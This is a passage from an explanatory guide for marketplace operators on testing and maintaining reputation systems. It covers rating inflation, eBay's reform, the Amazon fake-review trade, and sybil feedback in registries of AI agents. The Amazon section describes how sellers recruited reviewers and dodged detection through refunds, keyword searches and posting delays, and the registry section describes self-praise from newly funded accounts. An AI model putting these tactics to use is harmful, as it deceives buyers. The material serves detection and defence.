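| Travos, which also counts how certain the rating is | Yes | Yes, but only slightly | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Estimate of the agent's patience | Yes | Yes | Below 0.1 | 0.02 |

The operator needs all four measurements. In the first row, the score has a single fixed point only because every agent uses up its reputation and ends near the bottom. In the second row, an agent's best plan is to build up a reputation, exploit it and start again.

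The mechanism that estimates patience did best, but this test suited it because every agent could do the same favours, so patience determined which agents would return one. Hazard and Singh note in the earlier version of their paper that this mechanism adapts less easily than some others to a continuous range of behaviour. A site where sellers also differ in skill should repeat the measurements in a simulation that includes those differences.

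The program checks every sequence of decisions long enough to cover 95% of the value of the future. A discount factor of 0.8 requires 14 decisions, which gives 16,384 sequences, while 0.9 requires 29 decisions and more than 500 million sequences. For patient agents, the operator will usually need an attacker that learns, even though it may miss the best plan.

### What a pass shows

Passing the test shows only that a mechanism withstood the strategies the simulated attacker could use and managed to find. Even a search through all 16,384 sequences covers only an agent that grants or refuses favours. To test an agent that opens a second account, the operator would have to add that action to the simulation. Nash-Detect's training likewise covers only mixtures of five strategies, and Dou and colleagues warn that a real spammer may use another.

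The operator can test how much a defence depends on having been trained on an attack by leaving out one kind of attack at a time. With six kinds, it trains the defence on five, tests it on the sixth, and repeats this until each kind has been left out once. Suppose the attacks used in training mislead 2% of buyers, and five of the left-out attacks mislead between 2% and 4%, but the other misleads 15%. The defence then has a gap specific to that attack. Adding the attack to the training set may close the gap, but another unfamiliar attack could still do as much harm.

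The 15% isn't an upper limit either, because all six attacks came from the same designers. The operator can give outsiders the rules and test accounts, and pay them for finding other attacks based on the damage they demonstrate. It should repeat the test whenever attackers gain a new ability, such as cheaper accounts or a better language model. It should also run some tests with the detector switched off. The losses in those tests will show how much protection the deposits and the caps on open orders provide when the detector misses an attack.

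## Measure erosion in a running system and respond to it

A reputation mechanism that passes every test before launch can still erode later, as raters change their habits and sellers find tricks the testers missed. Erosion is a decline over time in how well the score predicts sellers' behaviour. It is easy to overlook because buyers still see plausible scores and new ratings keep arriving. The operator should start measuring in the first months to have a baseline for later comparisons.

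### What to track

The most direct measure is how well scores predict later outcomes. Each month the operator can save every seller's score, then check how many of the seller's next orders end in a refund, a dispute or a failed test purchase. It then draws random pairs of sellers and counts how often the one with the higher score did better, counting a tied score as half. Guessing would get 50%, so a fall from 75% to 60% in two years means the score has lost 15 of the 25 percentage points by which it beat guessing.

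The outcome used to test a reputation score shouldn't be another rating, because both may become inflated together. The operator also needs the overall failure rate, because a score that deters cheating leaves fewer differences between sellers to predict. If the score's predictions get worse and failures don't fall, the score is probably eroding.

As ratings bunch at the top of the scale, they become less useful for telling sellers apart. If 33% of ratings are perfect, two ratings picked at random are both perfect 11% of the time. If 85% are perfect, this happens 72% of the time.

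The operator can also remove the ratings it suspects and recalculate every score. A seller with 40 genuine ratings that average 4.0 and 20 suspect ratings of 5 has a score of 4.33, which falls to 4.0 without the suspect ones. Some sellers will have no ratings left, and the operator should count them separately because they have no new score to include in an average change.

False ratings also have a market price, which the operator can learn by answering ads from people who sell them. It should record both the price and how many sellers on the site are buying. If the price rises and fewer sellers buy, fakes have probably become harder to supply. If the price rises and more sellers buy, fakes have probably become more valuable, which is a bad sign. The operator should also adjust the price for detection. If a fake costs $15 and the site immediately removes half of all fakes, each surviving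 fake costs $30.

### Why a count of removed fakes misleads

Many sites report how many fake reviews they have removed. That number depends both on how many fakes people post and on how many the site catches:

| Situation | Fakes posted | Share caught | Fakes removed | Fakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Cheating doubles | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
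| Detection improves | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Fakes become harder to spot | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Cheats give up | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |

A rise in removals can mean that cheating has increased or that detection has improved, and a fall can mean that the detector is failing or that most cheats have stopped.

To tell these cases apart, the operator needs an estimate of the fakes it missed. It can post its own fakes and see how many the detector catches, or it can compare two detectors that use different evidence. Suppose one uses payments and flags 400 fakes, the other uses wording and flags 300, and 120 appear on both lists. The wording detector has found 120 of the 400 fakes flagged by the payment detector, or 30%. If it catches the same share of all fakes, there are about 1,000, and the two detectors together have missed about 420. The estimate will be too low if both detectors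 tend to catch the same easy fakes.

### How eBay stopped sellers from retaliating

Some erosion comes from genuine customers who don't report what they think. On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and then give the same rating back. In 2008, eBay removed the threat of retaliation by barring sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

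Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, studied this kind of reciprocity in laboratory markets modelled on rating patterns from eBay and other sites. They changed how feedback passed between the two sides, and the changes that controlled reciprocity made ratings more accurate and increased trust and the efficiency of trade.

A site can bring the problem back by letting buyers and sellers agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. A seller can then leave a bad rating just to have something to trade. Bolton and colleagues examined this kind of gaming in *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?* (2018).

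Field evidence on eBay's reform agrees with the laboratory results. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) reports that Klein and colleagues (2016) found the reform made scores more informative and buyers more satisfied. Airbnb tried a gentler change, revealing both sides' reviews simultaneously so that neither side could write its review in response to the other's. Fradkin and colleagues found that this cut the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

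According to a 2015 paper by Nosko and Tadelis, the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. Scores this close together can still help a buyer who knows that 98% is a poor record. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and a survey. They estimated that after 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type is above 95%, even though ratings are biased. This estimate doesn't show how quickly buyers would notice that a good seller had started to cheat.

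### When raters lower their standards

Ratings can also drift upwards where nobody can retaliate with a rating. Filippas and colleagues studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for jobs such as programming and data entry. The site reveals both sides' ratings together, or after 14 days if only one side has left one. The average worker rating still rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data on.

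To check whether employers had simply become happier with the work, the researchers compared the public ratings with private answers that the site collected but showed to nobody else. At first the site asked employers whether they would hire the worker again. About 15% said probably or definitely not, yet fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars.

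From June 2014, the site instead asked employers to rate privately, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months these private scores fell, while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Employers were therefore rating workers more generously in public even as they became less satisfied.

To compare ratings over a longer period, the researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment, then applied it to later comments. The actual average rose from 3.96 in 2006 to 4.86 in 2016, but the program predicted an average of only 4.25 for the 2016 comments. So 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%, came from lower standards. For example, employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

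The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. Comments may also have become kinder, which would make the true share higher than the program's estimate.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the drift to the fact that employers who give a bad rating may feel guilty about harming the worker's prospects or fear an angry message. In March 2015 the site began publishing the private scores as averages, updated after every five new scores so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of written comments changed little. Since employers were still largely anonymous, the rise suggests that many didn't want to hurt the worker.

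In the researchers' model, suppose half of all workers are good and satisfy employers 80% of the time, while the rest do so 20% of the time. If every employer told the truth, 80% of workers with a good rating would be good. If only 40% of dissatisfied employers told the truth and the rest gave good ratings, 80% of all workers would get a good rating, but only 57.5% of those would be good. A bad rating would mean the same as before, because only dissatisfied employers give one. An operator should therefore check what each rating predicts, since the top rating can become less informative even when the bottom one does not.

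The model explains why ratings are too high better than why they keep rising. With only two grades, the pay gap between well-rated and badly rated workers shrinks as more employers lie. An honest bad rating then does less harm, so employers have less reason to lie. The paper's argument for continuing inflation requires more than two grades. Once five stars is normal, four looks bad, and employers who used to give four start to give five.

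An operator can watch for this drift by privately asking a small sample of raters what they thought. The operator shouldn't count these answers toward the score, or raters may start to inflate them too. Showing percentiles instead of stars spreads the scores out, but it adds no information and may make an honest four-star rating hurt the worker even more.

### How sellers bought reviews on Amazon

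Sellers can also buy the ratings they want. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed this trade directly for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021). Between October 2019 and June 2020, their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 of the promoted products on Amazon. The researchers dated each campaign by the seller's first and last posts, and tracked the product's ratings, sales rank and search position.

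From late March to October 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, although some people belonged to several groups. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers told reviewers to find the product by searching for keywords, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon. They usually also asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting.

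The seller's main cost was the product itself. He refunded the price, but he had already received most of it from the sale, after Amazon's commission.

The products didn't look suspicious beforehand. They had an average rating of 4.4 stars, slightly higher than their competitors' average, and a median of 45 reviews. A detector that looked only at new or badly rated products would have missed most of them.

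Once a fake-review campaign began, the number of reviews per week nearly doubled, and the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars. Estimated sales went from about 16 units a week to 20. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks. After the campaigns ended, sales fell, ratings dropped below their earlier level, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. This counts against the theory that good sellers buy fake reviews as advertising. The share of one-star reviews rose most sharply for products on sale for less than 60 days, so new sellers weren't simply using fakes to get good products noticed.

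Sellers often cut prices and bought advertisements at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 provided a better test. Sherry He and colleagues compared 74 products whose campaigns began around the time of the purge with 1,307 whose campaigns began at other times. The purge removed most of the benefit for the 74 products.

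Amazon ranks products by sales, with the bestseller at 1. The other products' rank number fell by about 31% relative to the 74. (The paper's text gives 45.5%, but its coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale means 31%.) The researchers found no difference when they repeated the comparison as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or four weeks later.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that bought fakes, compared with 23% on other products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photographs, which suggests that Amazon was choosing well. But it acted slowly, as the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. The products also kept their better search positions for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

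In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, a researcher on a follow-up study describes another way to find products with fake reviews. Sellers who buy fake reviews draw on a fairly small pool of reviewers, so their products form unusual clusters in the network of products and reviewers. Better wording doesn't hide these clusters, so a seller who wants to avoid detection has to find reviewers who haven't worked for other cheats.

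The data come from before language models could write convincing reviews cheaply. That change matters most on sites where anyone can post, because writing was a large part of the work of faking a review there. On Amazon, a seller who wanted a fake review marked as a verified purchase still had to arrange a purchase and find an account with a believable history. An operator facing machine-written reviews should rely less on wording and more on evidence that takes money or time to produce.

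### When removing suspect feedback leaves no score

The public registries for AI agents under the ERC-8004 standard show what can happen when leaving feedback costs almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers their first months on three blockchains, from January to 13 May 2026. By the end of that period, the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

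The registries stop an owner from rating his own agent using his registered account, but he can open another account, send it a little money for transaction fees and leave praise from there. The researchers used these payments to trace reviewers' accounts. For each one, they looked up which account first sent it money, then which account first funded that one, and so on back to a common source. They treated accounts with the same source as a possible coordinated group, and combined groups that used the same funding account on different blockchains.

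| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Feedback from flagged reviewers | Rated agents | Rated agents left with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 1,559 | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 4,310 | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% |

The share of flagged reviewers is a poor guide to the damage. BNB Smart Chain had the lowest share, but those reviewers left nearly all its feedback. Of the 3,510 agents there with any flagged feedback, 3,356 had no other feedback, so removing it left them without a score. On Ethereum, most agents had at least one reviewer whom the method didn't flag.

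Where some feedback remained after the removal, scores moved in different directions. On Ethereum, the median displayed score had been 11 points too high. On BNB Smart Chain, it had been 9.1 points too low, which could reflect attacks on rivals or automated reviewers that gave everyone middling scores. An average over all three chains would have hidden both changes.

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. Unrelated customers who withdraw money from the same exchange account, for example, can have the same first funder, so Zhang and colleagues call the groups candidate campaigns when they cite these figures. Other evidence makes coordination more plausible. Some groups reviewed many agents in turn, giving each one the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer left 1,181 records for a single agent.

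Even without the funding evidence, the feedback would be hard to trust. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of feedback records included no proof of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer that agents use to pay for services. The median cost of leaving feedback there was $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, or 259 times as much.

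The registry's summary function also takes a plain average and accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero. The researchers recommend a median, among other changes. A median stops one extreme rating from dominating, but it can't help where suspect reviewers supply most of the ratings, as they did on Base.

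Ratings in the labour market had once been more informative, but the researchers found no early period of reliable feedback in these registries. They also didn't measure whether anybody lost money by trusting the scores. An operator in this position should show "not enough evidence" instead of a score, and concentrate on getting some feedback from real customers.

### Choosing a response

The operator should first work out whether the ratings are fake, coerced or merely generous. Deleting fake ratings won't help if real customers are afraid to complain, and banning sellers won't make generous employers rate more strictly.

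**Deleting fake reviews** works only if the site does it before the seller has recovered what he paid for them. Suppose a seller pays $300 for 20 fake reviews, which bring him an extra $10 a day while they are up. If the site deletes them after 53 days, he has earned $530. If it deletes them within 30 days, he makes no profit. But if his better search position outlasts the reviews and brings him $5 a day for another 60 days, he earns $400 even when the site deletes them after ten days, which is $100 more than he paid. Sherry He and colleagues suggest lowering a product's search position when its fake reviews are deleted, though nobody tried this during their study.

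**Down-weighting** reduces the influence of doubtful ratings without removing them. The labour market gives more weight to ratings from larger contracts. Filippas and colleagues argue that fake ratings are impossible there because only an employer who has completed a contract can leave a rating. The Amazon trade casts doubt on this, since those reviewers did buy the products. A worker could also arrange a sham contract, although a large one would cost more in fees.

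*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* proposes limiting the influence of accounts that share a funder. The researchers haven't tested this rule against attackers who know about it and fund each account separately. A flow-based defence would not require guessing which accounts belong together.

**Public labels** leave a fake review up but mark it as fake. In laboratory experiments by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020), which He and colleagues cite, labels could increase people's trust in the site. Labels might also deter sellers, since buyers would see who had cheated, but greater trust isn't evidence of less cheating. A seller could buy obvious fakes for a rival's product to get that product labelled, so the site needs evidence of who paid for the reviews.

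Bans tend to move the trade elsewhere unless a new identity is expensive, so requiring a deposit would make them harder to escape. Facebook periodically deleted the review groups, but they soon reappeared. The study by He and colleagues can't show whether removing products or banning sellers for buying reviews would have worked, because they didn't see Amazon do either.

Legal penalties can reach people a site can't punish. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case in February 2019 against a firm that had bought fake reviews on Amazon. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in May 2020, but the Facebook groups were still active that October.

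Both countries have since strengthened their laws. A US rule in force since October 2024 allows civil penalties for knowingly buying or selling fake reviews, including machine-written ones. The UK has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. The UK authority can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Fines on sites may have a more lasting effect than fines on sellers, because in the inspection game sellers cheat less when the operator loses more by failing to catch them.

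The evidence on what cheats did next is uneven:

| Response | What happened to the manipulation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| eBay's ban on negative ratings by sellers | Sellers lost this way to retaliate, and scores became more informative | Field study by Klein and colleagues, supported by laboratory work |
| Amazon's usual deletions | It continued, because most campaigns ended before the deletions | Direct observation by He and colleagues |
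| Amazon's purge of March 2020 | Sellers caught by it gained little, but recruiting continued afterwards | Comparison of products for the gains, observation for the recruiting |
| Facebook's removal of groups | It moved to new groups | Direct observation by He and colleagues |
| Limits on accounts with a common funder | Unknown | A proposal without a test |
| Public labels | Unknown, although trust in the site rose | Laboratory experiments |
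| Early legal cases | Recruiting continued | Timing only, since there might have been more without them |

An operator can get better evidence by introducing a response in some product categories before others. For example, for three months it might delete fake reviews within a week and reset search positions in a randomly chosen half of its categories. It should compare failed test purchases and the price of fake reviews in the two halves. It should also check whether the same sellers have started buying fake reviews in the other half or on another site, because that would make the new policy look more successful than it was.
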